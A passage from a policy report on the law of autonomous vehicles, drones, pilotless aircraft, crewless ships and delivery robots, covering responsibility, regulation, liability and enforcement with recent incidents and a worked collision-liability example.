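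Opponents reply that Congress would remove working protections before replacing them. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected to bills that would "eliminate state and local consumer laws" while weakening federal powers. Under the transport bill, the federal standard for lorries might not exist for two years, and such deadlines often slip.

The construction zone case gives opponents their best evidence. Waymo recalled its cars under federal law in June, but they entered another closure in November, and the state banned them from freeways within a week. NHTSA can press for another recall, but if a company refuses, the agency has to prove a defect, which can take months. If NHTSA had been the only agency able to act, Waymo's cars might have stayed on the freeways until the company chose to remove them.

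It isn't clear whether the SELF DRIVE Act would have prevented the ban. California could argue that keeping cars off freeways is traffic regulation, which the bill leaves to states. Waymo could reply that a permit condition based on the software's performance is a vehicle safety rule. Congress could avoid that dispute by letting an accepted federal safety case replace state approval of the vehicle's design, while expressly allowing states to restrict fleets that behave dangerously on their roads. States should also keep the right to collect crash and mileage reports, because without them they would have trouble knowing when to act.

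## Drones and pilotless aircraft

American states and the federal government have less room to dispute who regulates aircraft than who regulates road vehicles, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the aircraft, the crew and the airspace. Air law also has a simpler starting point for deciding who is responsible, because every flight has a pilot in command.

### The pilot in command

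Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule as far as the emergency requires, but may have to explain the decision to the FAA. Blanks, Cook and colleagues point out in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* that the rules give this power only to the pilot, not to the company running the flight.

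Most small commercial drones fall under Part 107, a set of rules in force since 2016. The pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight for the whole flight unless the FAA grants a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The pilot must also inspect the drone before take-off and give way to all other aircraft. One person flying one drone over a field can meet these requirements.

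Suppose one person watches 20 delivery drones on a map. Software has planned the routes, somebody else has loaded the parcels, and the person can't see the sky around any of the drones. If a drone gets close to a helicopter, the person may have only seconds to notice which drone it is. The law could still call this person the pilot in command of all 20 flights, but they would mostly take the blame for other people's decisions.

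A pilot's power to depart from the rules in an emergency is harder to reassign than the blame. Blanks and colleagues suggest that a company could write these departures in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. That should work for predictable failures, such as a lost radio link. It would have helped less in an unforeseen emergency like the one in 2009, when an airliner lost both engines over New York and the captain landed it on the Hudson River.

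### The American plan for flights beyond sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody watches the drone directly. By 3 December 2026 the FAA had still not issued the final rule, which may differ from the proposal. It had already missed a presidential deadline of 1 February, according to DroneXL (2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House has been reviewing the text since 10 July and that Congress's deadline is 7 December.

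The proposal covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and fly no higher than 400 feet, according to Holland & Knight (2025). It would move most of the responsibility from a pilot to an organisation. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at certified companies. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Both would need security checks but not a pilot's certificate.

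Companies with small fleets, light drones and limited plans could get a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate. To get one, a company would need a training programme and a safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing hazards), and the FAA would examine its plans closely. In both cases, the FAA would have to approve where the company flies, and would decide case by case whether it could fly several drones at once.

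The reporting duties are stricter in some ways than those for driverless cars. A company would have to report any flight that caused more than $500 in property damage, as well as losses of control and some malfunctions. It would also have to report each drone's total flight hours, so the FAA could calculate every company's crash rate, which the federal road safety regulator can't do for driverless cars.

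DroneUp, a drone company, "unequivocally opposes" dropping the remote pilot. It argues that this would weaken the American system of certifying aviators, and that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous term. The company has a point about qualifications. A coordinator choosing between two bad landing sites needs to know something about airspace and weather, and a permit would not require the training programme that a certificate does. But the FAA could test coordinators' knowledge without treating each of them as if they commanded 20 aircraft.

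### Who gives way

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns near misses with crewed aircraft. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on Part 108 discussed it, according to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Drones would normally have priority over a crewed aircraft, reversing the present rule, but would have to give way if the aircraft was:

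- broadcasting its position, through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports
- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- over one of the most densely populated areas.

A drone can easily detect an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but detecting one that doesn't takes expensive equipment. The FAA would require that equipment only around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting would have to spot the drone.

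Pilots would find it very difficult to see a drone in time to avoid it. FAA guidance has long allowed about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, decide what to do and get out of its way. If a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second meets an oncoming drone flying at 30, they close at 80 metres per second, so the pilot has to see the drone from a kilometre away. At that distance, a drone two metres across looks the size of a 2-millimetre dot held a metre from the eye. A rule requiring pilots to avoid drones would therefore do little to prevent collisions, though it would make clear who was to blame for them.

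The FAA considered making all crewed aircraft broadcast their position below 500 feet, but didn't propose it because of the cost. Many commenters favoured the requirement, preferably with cheap portable devices. A smaller group said drone companies should bear more of the cost because they are newcomers. In January 2026 the FAA asked for further comments on which devices exist and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. The warning would matter because a pilot whose device had failed would otherwise lose priority over drones without knowing it.

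### Europe and Britain

European Union rules sort drone flights into three categories by risk. A drone under 25 kilograms that stays within its pilot's sight and below 120 metres is usually in the open category and doesn't need permission for each flight. The specific category covers most riskier flights, including parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight, and usually requires authorisation from a national regulator. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those with passengers, and is regulated much like ordinary aviation.

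To get an authorisation, a company normally works through a standard risk assessment. It first scores the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A parachute may lower that score. The company then scores the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two scores together give a level from one to six, and at higher levels the company must provide stronger evidence about the drone's design, the crew's training and the company's procedures.

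The company must also name a remote pilot for each flight. If nobody can interrupt the flight, the company must instead make sure its procedures properly allocate the pilot's tasks. These rules are more cautious than the American proposal because they still require one identifiable pilot by default.

Britain kept the three categories after leaving the European Union, and its Civil Aviation Authority adopted its own version of the risk assessment in 2025. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the authority has mostly kept drones apart from other aircraft, either by reserving a block of airspace or by allowing flights where other aircraft rarely go, such as close beside a railway or power line. This largely avoids the American argument over who gives way, but a national delivery service could hardly operate in reserved blocks, since each one keeps other aircraft out.

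### Three Amazon crashes

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes accident records, carries the NTSB's factual report. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area's rooftops at about 6:58 a.m. and found nothing in the way. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was due around midday.

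At 9:49 an Amazon delivery drone flying at about 200 feet hit the boom of a crane in Arizona. The crane operator stopped work and was assessing the strike when a second drone hit. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. The air was calm and visibility was ten miles. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and said they would resume the day after, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025).

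The factual report doesn't give a probable cause. The scanning timetable was clearly a weakness, though, because with two scans a day a new crane could stand in the drones' path for about four hours before anyone looked. The drones also failed to avoid the crane by themselves. Someone watching the flights on a map could have done little to prevent the first strike, because the crane wouldn't have been on the map.

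Two of Amazon's drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. Their lidar sensors misread rain as the ground, so the drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 200 feet would hit the ground at about 77 mph.

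The latest crash was on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. A drone had delivered its package and was climbing away when it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The drone came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and got caught in power lines, so the electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Amazon reported no injuries. The FAA is investigating but has no findings yet.

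The important decisions in Arizona and Oregon were how often to scan for cranes and whether to release a software update. A company makes those decisions, not a pilot during a flight, which is a good reason for Part 108 to hold the organisation responsible.

### Finding out whose drone it is

The drones' owners were known after these crashes, but police who see an unfamiliar drone over a stadium can't read a number plate from the ground. Most registered drones in the United States must therefore use Remote ID, a radio broadcast that works rather like a number plate and gives an identifying number and the drone's position, height and speed. Drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the position of the controller, while older drones with an add-on module broadcast the take-off point instead.

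Anyone nearby can receive a drone's Remote ID broadcast, often with a phone app. Only the FAA and the police agencies it authorises can match the ID number to a registered owner. This keeps the owner's name private, but some pilots worry that strangers can still see where they are standing.

Remote ID works best for identifying drone operators who obey the law. Recreational drones under 250 grams are generally exempt, and someone smuggling drugs into a prison is unlikely to broadcast a registered number. The signal has a short range, so police need a receiver nearby. A drone following a preprogrammed route may not need anyone at its controller, so the operator may have left by the time officers reach the broadcast position. This hardly matters for a delivery company, because the registration identifies the company. Part 108 would also require Remote ID.

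The European version also broadcasts the operator's registration number, so police don't have to work from the drone's serial number alone. Britain began requiring Remote ID on many new drones in January 2026 and plans to extend it to most older ones in 2028.

### Who may bring a drone down

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a serious federal crime, even if it is flying over the shooter's own property. Until recently, only four federal departments (Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy) had clear power to disable drones, and they could not cover every site. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that officials had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American World Cup venues by 20 June. An operator who flies into restricted airspace may face a penalty of up to $100,000, confiscation or criminal charges, according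 to Holland & Knight (2026), but punishing the operator afterwards does not stop a drone carrying explosives from reaching its target.

In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act extended the power to act against drones to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. It exempts them from laws such as the Wiretap Act and the ban on destroying aircraft (Fox Rothschild, 2026). An interim rule of 1 July 2026 sets out the conditions, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Officers can take an online course to detect and track drones and warn their operators, but they generally need a two-week residential course run by the FBI to disable or seize control of a drone.

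Before acting, a trained officer must determine that a threat is credible, and the response must be proportionate to it. The agency needs a signed plan for each operation and may use only approved equipment. It must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system meant to disable drones, and report what happened within 48 hours of using it. It can't use these powers solely to disrupt people exercising free speech rights, so a drone filming a protest isn't a lawful target for that reason alone. Contractors can't get certified, which rules out a stadium's private guards.

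By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies, so most American police forces still can't lawfully disable a drone. The new powers expire at the end of 2031, according to FCC (2026).

The mobile phone industry has challenged part of the scheme. The Communications Act bars deliberate interference with licensed radio signals, but the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* explains the communications regulator's view that trained officers acting under the new law are not liable under that ban. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), the industry's trade association replied in August that Congress never granted this exemption. It also argued that the regulator had ignored the risk to lawful communications, and asked for a monitored pilot programme first. The request seems sensible,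 because people near a threatened stadium may need to phone for help. The regulator's temporary permission to use the airwaves lasts 180 days from early July, so it will expire around the end of December unless it is renewed.

British police can order a person to land a drone if they reasonably suspect that the person is controlling it and that it has been involved in an offence. They can also get authorisation to interfere with a drone used for certain crimes. Householders have no right to shoot down a drone in either country.

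### Paying for damage on the ground

Britain has had strict liability for damage aircraft cause on the ground since 1920. Under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, an aircraft's owner must pay for injury or damage caused by the aircraft in flight or by anything that falls from it. The main exception is when the victim's own negligence contributed to the harm. Someone who hires an aircraft without a crew for more than 14 days is liable instead of the owner.

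The section isn't limited to aircraft with people on board, so it should cover drones. If the Huntington Woods crash had happened in Britain, the owner of the roof would only have had to show that the drone caused the damage. Amazon could then have tried to recover the compensation from anyone else at fault. In this respect, a person in Britain hit by a delivery drone is better off than one hit by a driverless car, because the government hadn't published the list of cars covered by the 2018 insurance law.

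Commercial drones in Britain also need insurance. The minimum cover for those under 500 kilograms is about $1 million, which is low for a severe brain injury. Unidentified drones are a bigger problem, because strict liability is little use to victims if nobody can find the owner. The Motor Insurers' Bureau pays the victims of untraced drivers, but no similar body covers drones.

In the United States, state law determines who pays for damage a drone causes on the ground. A few states, including Delaware and New Jersey, make aircraft owners strictly liable, but most require proof of negligence or a defective product. If a drone falls on someone's roof, a court may infer negligence from the fall itself. Part 107 doesn't require insurance, so a successful claim against a small operator, such as a wedding photographer, could still go unpaid.

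Liability is harder to assign when police disable a drone and it falls on a bystander. The SAFER SKIES Act's exemptions from criminal law don't determine who compensates the victim. In the United States, the bystander would usually have to sue the city or state that employs the officers, and many states limit such claims. The claim might fail if the officers had acted carefully. In Britain, the drone's owner would probably have to pay under section 76, which seems fair if the owner had flown it illegally. An American city that brings down a drone over a crowd should arguably pay for any injuries even if its officers were careful, because the bystanders had no say in the decision.

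### Passenger aircraft without a pilot

China was the first country to approve a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. In October 2023 its aviation authority certified the EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang. The aircraft has two seats and 16 propellers, and flies short preset routes. In March 2025 the authority gave an EHang subsidiary and a partner company operating certificates that allowed them to offer paid sightseeing flights.

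American projects are further behind. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, first flew its four-seat pilotless aircraft in December 2025 and was aiming to carry passengers around the end of the decade. Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna cargo plane with nobody on board in 2023. Joby and Archer, two better-known developers of electric air taxis, plan to start with pilots. Part 108 wouldn't cover passenger flights, because its permitted uses are work such as deliveries and surveying. A loaded EH216-S would also exceed the rule's weight limit.

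In China, staff at a ground command centre watch the flights and can order an aircraft to turn back or land. Wisk intends one supervisor to oversee up to three aircraft, mainly by giving instructions, such as diverting to another landing site. Both arrangements resemble remote assistance for cars, but a car in trouble can usually stop and wait for advice, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

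A battery-powered aircraft flying at 100 kilometres per hour with five minutes of charge left can reach only places within about 8 kilometres. The supervisor can choose among those places, speak to the passengers and send an ambulance, but can't create a landing site where the company hasn't planned one. If the radio link fails, the aircraft's software has to select the landing site. A thunderstorm could also force all three of a supervisor's aircraft to divert at the same time, perhaps to the same landing pad.

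Someone may have to decide whether to land an aircraft on a football pitch in breach of the rules. Blanks and colleagues quote the European regulator's principle that "a human is always in command", which would give that decision to the supervisor. But the supervisor can make it only while the link to the aircraft works, so regulators will have to decide before the first flight which rules the software may break if the link fails.

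## Ships and boats without crews

Unlike an aircraft, a ship whose engine fails can float for days, but it may be hundreds of miles from anyone who could repair it. Because help can be so far away, maritime law gives one person, the master, wide authority and many duties. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to have a qualified master in charge but doesn't specify where the master must be.

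In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted rules that let a ship's master work ashore. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), each ship should still have a human master with the means to intervene, no matter how much of the work is done by software.

### The master's duties from ashore

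Final authority is, on paper, the master's easiest duty to transfer to a remote centre. The code keeps the principle that an owner may not stop a master from taking a decision the master considers necessary for safety. But a master in a remote centre may work much closer to the owner's managers than a master at sea does. Slowing a ship for bad weather could be harder when the people paying for the delay can walk in and ask about it.

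A proper lookout is harder to transfer to shore. The international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep one by sight, hearing and any other available means. Cameras and microphones can relay images and sound to a person ashore, and a thermal camera may pick out an unlit boat that an officer on the bridge would miss. But the regulations don't settle whether watching a screen counts as "sight", and spray on a lens or a weak satellite link can leave the remote officer seeing much less than they would through a window.

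Good seamanship means taking the precautions that an experienced sailor would, including breaking a collision rule to avoid immediate danger. Sailors rely partly on what they feel, such as a new vibration or a change in how the ship rolls. Under the code, a stability system should measure the ship's motion continuously and suggest a safer speed or course. The system replaces some of what a sailor would feel, but only for problems its designers thought to measure.

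Helping people in distress is the hardest duty to perform remotely. A master who learns that someone is in danger at sea must go to their aid, unless that would seriously endanger the ship or the people on it. A crewless ship can relay radio calls, light up the water and shelter a liferaft from the wind, but it has no crew to lift an unconscious person several metres up its side.

IMO's safety committee decided in June 2025 that crewless ships should be able to help people in distress at sea, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). IMO's code for these ships calls for rescue equipment that is safe to use without a crew, a place for survivors to stay and a way for them to talk to the remote centre. These measures could save someone strong enough to climb aboard, but probably not someone with severe hypothermia. A remote master will also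 have one less reason to refuse a rescue, because no crew will be put in danger.

### What the code asks for

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more. The IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships. It does not cover passenger ships or warships.

In an earlier review of its treaties, IMO had sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

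1. Some functions are automated, but seafarers on board are in control.
2. People ashore control the ship, with seafarers on board.
3. People ashore control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's software makes the decisions itself.

The code replaces this scale with "modes of operation" for individual functions, and the modes can change during a voyage. This fits real ships better, because a ship might navigate itself across open water, follow remote commands near the coast and take on a crew to dock.

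Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The master may be ashore only if nobody is on board. Read literally, this means that once a crewless ship has picked up a fisherman, its master should be on board too. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, since they also expect survivors to talk to a remote centre, but the mandatory version should make an exception for rescues.

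A remote centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and surveyors must test the connection to each one. The centre's operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers doing the same work. The code sets no maximum number of ships per centre or per master, although adding a second ship may require a review of the original approval.

The connection should keep working after any single failure. If it drops, the ship should enter a fallback state, the maritime counterpart of a car's minimal risk condition. Near the coast this might mean dropping anchor, which the ship should be able to do automatically or on a remote command. A ship can't anchor in the deep ocean, so it would drift there if it lost power.

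Operators need to keep a ship's logs for only 30 days, whereas California requires driverless car companies to keep crash recordings for three years. Accident investigators can ask for the logs at once, but a cargo owner or an injured sailor may take more than a month to find a lawyer, and by then the operator may have deleted the logs.

### A voluntary code until 2032

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary, so each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) decides whether to use it. IMO plans to draft a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

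Several governments consider that timetable unrealistic and would prefer 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee has agreed to a trial period in which countries will report how the voluntary code works, but it ran out of time to design the trial in May and postponed that work to its December meeting. Until countries report in a common format, there will be little evidence on which to base the binding rules.

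### What trials have shown

Crewless commercial ships are still rare. Michael Kei of ABS, which certifies ships, reports that the industry's attention has moved from fully crewless ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones (Kei 2026, in *MASS Momentum*). The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, designed to run without a crew, began carrying fertiliser in 2022 with people on board. Japan told a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) about trials involving four vessels and two remote centres.

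Machinery has caused at least as much trouble as navigation. In June 2021 the *Mayflower*, a 15-metre research vessel, set out to cross the Atlantic with nobody aboard and turned back within days because of a fault in its exhaust system. It completed the crossing in 2022, after generator problems forced it to stop in the Azores and again in Canada. An engineer on board could probably have fixed some of these faults at sea.

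Software and communication faults have also caused accidents. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. These were small, fast military craft, so the accidents are weak evidence about cargo ships. No operator of crewless ships has published mileage and crash figures comparable to Waymo's.

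American regulators may soon learn more from small research craft. The House Transportation Committee's *CGAA of 2025 Section by Section* describes a two-year pilot programme in which small uncrewed craft collecting data for the national ocean and weather agency are generally exempt from vessel rules that would hamper that work.

### A collision, with figures

Most maritime countries follow a 1910 convention under which each ship is liable for a collision in proportion to its fault. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in 1975. If a court can't tell which ship was more at fault, liability is split equally.

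Suppose a crewless cargo ship of 3,000 gross tonnage meets a trawler approaching from its left. The cargo ship must keep clear because the trawler is towing a net and displays the daytime signal for fishing, two black cones joined at their points. If both were ordinary powered vessels, the trawler would have to give way. The cargo ship's software misses the cones and holds its course, and the remote officer doesn't check the camera. The trawler's crew are sorting fish, with nobody on lookout. The trawler sinks in the collision, but everyone survives. A judge puts 75% of the blame on the cargo ship.

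| | Cargo ship | Trawler |
|---|---|---|
| Damage suffered | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Share of blame | 75% | 25% |
| Amount owed to the other side | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The cargo ship's owner therefore pays the trawler's owner the difference, $800,000. If the owner is abroad and won't pay, the trawler's owner can ask a court to arrest the ship in port until someone provides security for the claim. This gives the claimant an advantage over claimants in road accidents, because they can get hold of something valuable without finding a crew or even the owner.

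Shipowners can also limit what they pay for one accident, however large the losses. The main international convention bases the limit on the ship's tonnage and sets it in an International Monetary Fund accounting unit, taken here as $1.40. For property damage, the limit is 1.51 million units for the first 2,000 tons plus 604 units for each further ton, or about $3 million for this ship. The $800,000 claim is well below that.

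If two blameless fishermen had drowned and their families claimed $10 million, the families could seek it all from the cargo ship's owner, who could then claim a quarter from the trawler's owner. But the separate limit for deaths and injuries is about $5.9 million. Even if the families also draw on the property limit, the cargo ship's owner pays at most about $8.9 million towards total claims of $10.8 million, leaving about $1.9 million unpaid.

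### Is a software fault the owner's fault?

If a collision is nobody's fault, each side bears its own loss, so a shipowner may want to blame a hidden software defect. That defence wouldn't work in this example, because the owner is liable for the remote officer's failure to check the camera.

The owner has a better argument if the approved design didn't require anyone to keep watch, but English courts have been strict about similar excuses. In *The Merchant Prince* (1892), a ship's steering jammed and it hit a vessel at anchor. The owners still had to pay because they should have foreseen the problem and had other steering gear ready. A modern court could similarly ask whether the owner had tested the software on fishing signals.

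The hardest case is when the shipowner tested the software carefully but an outside developer made a mistake. A shipowner can be liable for cargo damage caused by a reputable repair yard's carelessness, as the House of Lords held in 1961, but no equivalent rule clearly applies to collisions. Extending the rule to a collision with a trawler, for example, would be fair because the trawler's owner had no say in choosing the software, while the shipowner can negotiate an indemnity from the developer. Otherwise the trawler's owner would have to sue the developer, which would be expensive, though the developer might not be entitled to limit its liability as a shipowner can.

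Owners lose the limit on their liability only if they personally intended the loss or were reckless, knowing that it would probably happen. A remote master's ordinary mistake wouldn't remove the limit, even if the master worked in the owner's headquarters. The limit was once easier to break in Britain. In *The Lady Gwendolen* (1965), a ship carrying Guinness sank another vessel in fog, and the brewery lost its limit because its managers had failed to notice that the master habitually went too fast in fog. Remote centres record much more about how a ship sails, so managers would find it harder to claim ignorance. Under today's test, however, failing to look at the records probably wouldn't be enough to break the limit.

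### Stopping a ship with nobody on it

On the high seas, usually only the flag state can order a ship to stop. Coastal states have more power within 12 nautical miles of shore, and a port state can inspect a foreign ship in its harbour and detain it if it's unsafe.

A coastguard would hail a crewless ship by radio, and the ship should relay the call to its remote centre. If a ship flees into international waters, the coastguard may chase it only after giving a signal to stop that the ship could see or hear. That rule was written for ships with somebody on the bridge, and a signal picked up only by a camera that nobody is monitoring might not satisfy it.

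Officers boarding a ship normally rely on its crew to slow down and lower a ladder. If the operators at the remote centre won't cooperate, officers would have to climb aboard, arrive by helicopter, or disable the propeller and tow the ship. Boarding may also set off the ship's defences, since under the code a ship should detect intruders. Force is easier to justify when it can't kill a crew, but officers first have to be sure that nobody is aboard, and a disabled tanker could still drift and pollute a coast.

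Taking a crewless ship's papers won't keep it in port if a remote centre abroad can start the engine, so inspectors should also physically disable the controls. They can check the ship's certificate to see which remote centres are approved to run it, but they have no power to inspect a centre in another country.

Prosecuting a remote master can be difficult. After a collision on the high seas, the Law of the Sea Convention lets only the flag state and the master's own country prosecute the master. If a Filipino master commands a Liberian-flagged ship from Norway, Norway apparently can't bring charges, although the master and most of the evidence are there.

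### Smuggling without a crew

Drug smugglers have more to gain from crewless vessels than most shipping companies do. In 2025 Colombia's navy announced that it had seized a remotely operated craft with two Starlink satellite antennas, designed to travel mostly below the surface. *Uncrewed and Under the Radar* (2025), from the British defence research institute RUSI, dates the capture to 2 July, but The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) reports that the navy found the craft in April. It could carry an estimated 1.5 tonnes for 500 to 800 nautical miles, far enough to reach Central America. It was empty, probably because its builders were still testing it.

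Removing a crew of three from a smuggling vessel makes room for about 240 kilograms more cocaine, worth about $7 million at a wholesale price of $30,000 a kilogram. Colombian analysts estimate that the remote-control equipment costs no more than $50,000. Police who seize the vessel also have no crew to arrest and question.

Until December 2025, the main American law on drug smuggling at sea applied to a person "while on board" a vessel, so someone steering one from a beach could argue that it didn't cover them. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Controlled Substance Onboard Vessels* (2025), supporters of a change argued that this wording hindered cases involving uncrewed craft. The new version, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§70503 Prohibited Acts* (2026), applies to anyone who places drugs on a vessel, or causes someone else to, with intent to distribute them, whether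 or not they are aboard.

That still wouldn't help with an empty craft like Colombia's. An American law of 2008 fits better. It makes it a crime to operate a stateless semi-submersible "by any means" on an international voyage with intent to evade detection, so the operator could be anywhere. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the craft carried drugs, because Congress passed the law in response to crews who sank their vessels, and the cocaine with them, when the coastguard approached.

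Other countries may have similar gaps. In The Maritime Executive's *"Narco-Drones" Are Here, and Our Maritime Laws Aren't Ready*, the law professors Natalie Klein and Rob McLaughlin point out that Australian law punishes a person who "transports" drugs but doesn't address someone who does so remotely. That person may not count as possessing the drugs either, so prosecutors might have to charge them with helping someone else commit a crime. If a Russian in Belarus steered drugs from Myanmar towards Australia, Australia might also struggle to claim jurisdiction.

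Somebody sent the craft on purpose in each of these cases, so there is no responsibility gap, but finding that person is difficult. Remote control may leave more evidence than a crew that refuses to talk, because a satellite antenna needs an account that someone has to pay for. A craft that follows a stored route with its antennas off would leave much less.

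## Delivery robots, security robots and machines used by police

Most delivery robots are lidded boxes on wheels that bring meals from nearby restaurants at about walking pace. Many largely drive themselves, with remote staff ready to help. They carry their company's branding and often an identification number, which usually makes them easier to trace. Traffic law mostly deals with pedestrians and vehicles, and delivery robots don't fit neatly into either category.

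### Pedestrian, vehicle or neither

In 2017 Virginia became the first American state to legalise delivery robots. According to FindLaw, its law gives them "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Pennsylvania's 2020 law adds that a robot "shall not be deemed a vehicle". *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices* reports that Pennsylvania's law brought the number of states with such laws to 14.

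If a robot has all of a pedestrian's rights, it has the same right to use a narrow pavement as a person walking towards it. New Hampshire avoids this by requiring robots to yield to people on foot, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*. Missouri's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives robots a pedestrian's responsibilities but not the rights.

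Virginia, Missouri and Utah set a limit of 10 mph on pavements, though Virginia at first allowed only robots under 50 pounds. That speed is high for a heavy machine. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, cites crash tests showing that a 60-kilogram robot moving at 11 km/h (about 7 mph) could cause severe injuries, especially to children. Uber's delivery robots in Philadelphia weigh 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, a robot of that weight moving at 10 mph would have about 2.4 times the energy of the test robot, but only 0.6 times at 5 mph. Serve and Coco, two of the largest operators, told CBS News Chicago that their robots can't exceed 5 mph, but a less cautious company could legally run its robots twice as fast in those three states.

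Utah and Florida require $100,000 of liability insurance for delivery robots. According to FindLaw's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, Florida's minimum applies to all of a company's robots together, so two serious injuries could easily exhaust it. California requires a driverless car company to have $5 million of coverage.

The walking charity Living Streets notes in *My pavements are not for sale* that Britain has no national framework for delivery robots. An 1835 law against driving carriages on footpaths may make the robots illegal, although it is arguable whether anyone "drives" a machine that steers itself. Starship's robots have nevertheless made deliveries in Milton Keynes since 2018. Speed limits and insurance depend largely on what each company agrees with the local council.

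### What an officer can do

An officer who wants to penalise someone for a robot's behaviour generally has to find the operator. Utah's definition of an operator excludes the customer and anyone who only arranges and dispatches the delivery, according to Counsel Stack, so a restaurant shouldn't get a ticket just for sending out a meal. Florida's original law required robots to carry a plate with the operator's name and contact details, according to the Florida House of Representatives' published text.

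Missouri bars robots from blocking public rights-of-way. If one does, an officer can call the company and, if nobody answers, move the robot aside. California's rule that companies must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds would be useful here, but the state wrote it for driverless cars.

In 2022 a Serve robot drove under police tape at Hollywood High School while officers were investigating a reported shooting, which turned out to be a hoax, according to 404 Media. A person who did that would risk arrest. But people generally commit an offence by entering a closed area only if they do so knowingly, so there may be nobody to charge unless a remote worker deliberately sent the robot through.

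### Collisions on the pavement

On 12 September 2025 a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. The robot then braked and Chaney hit it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve said the software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had instead put the robot in the way. The robot then sensed someone close by and came to a full stop, entering what Serve calls its "fail-safe state".

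A robot that stops is usually safe for a person on foot, who can step round it, but Chaney was accelerating to get past and had no time to avoid it. Engineers who treat a stationary robot as harmless have probably not thought enough about wheelchairs, or about blind people who may not know it is there. Within days of the collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire engine on an emergency call.

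In March 2026, a Serve delivery robot and a Coco delivery robot each smashed the glass of a Chicago bus shelter within a week of each other. The city said the companies would pay for the repairs, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Coco said it was the first time in over a million miles that one of its robots had hit "a structure like this". Serve has since changed how its robots behave near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

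The two companies reported a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles. There is no good human figure to compare this with, and the count depends on what the companies notice. One man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve's representative said the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim.

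A parking attendant at Arizona State University has sued Starship, alleging that a robot knocked her down in 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* lists a reported collision between a Waymo taxi and a Serve robot in December 2024.

### How cities have responded

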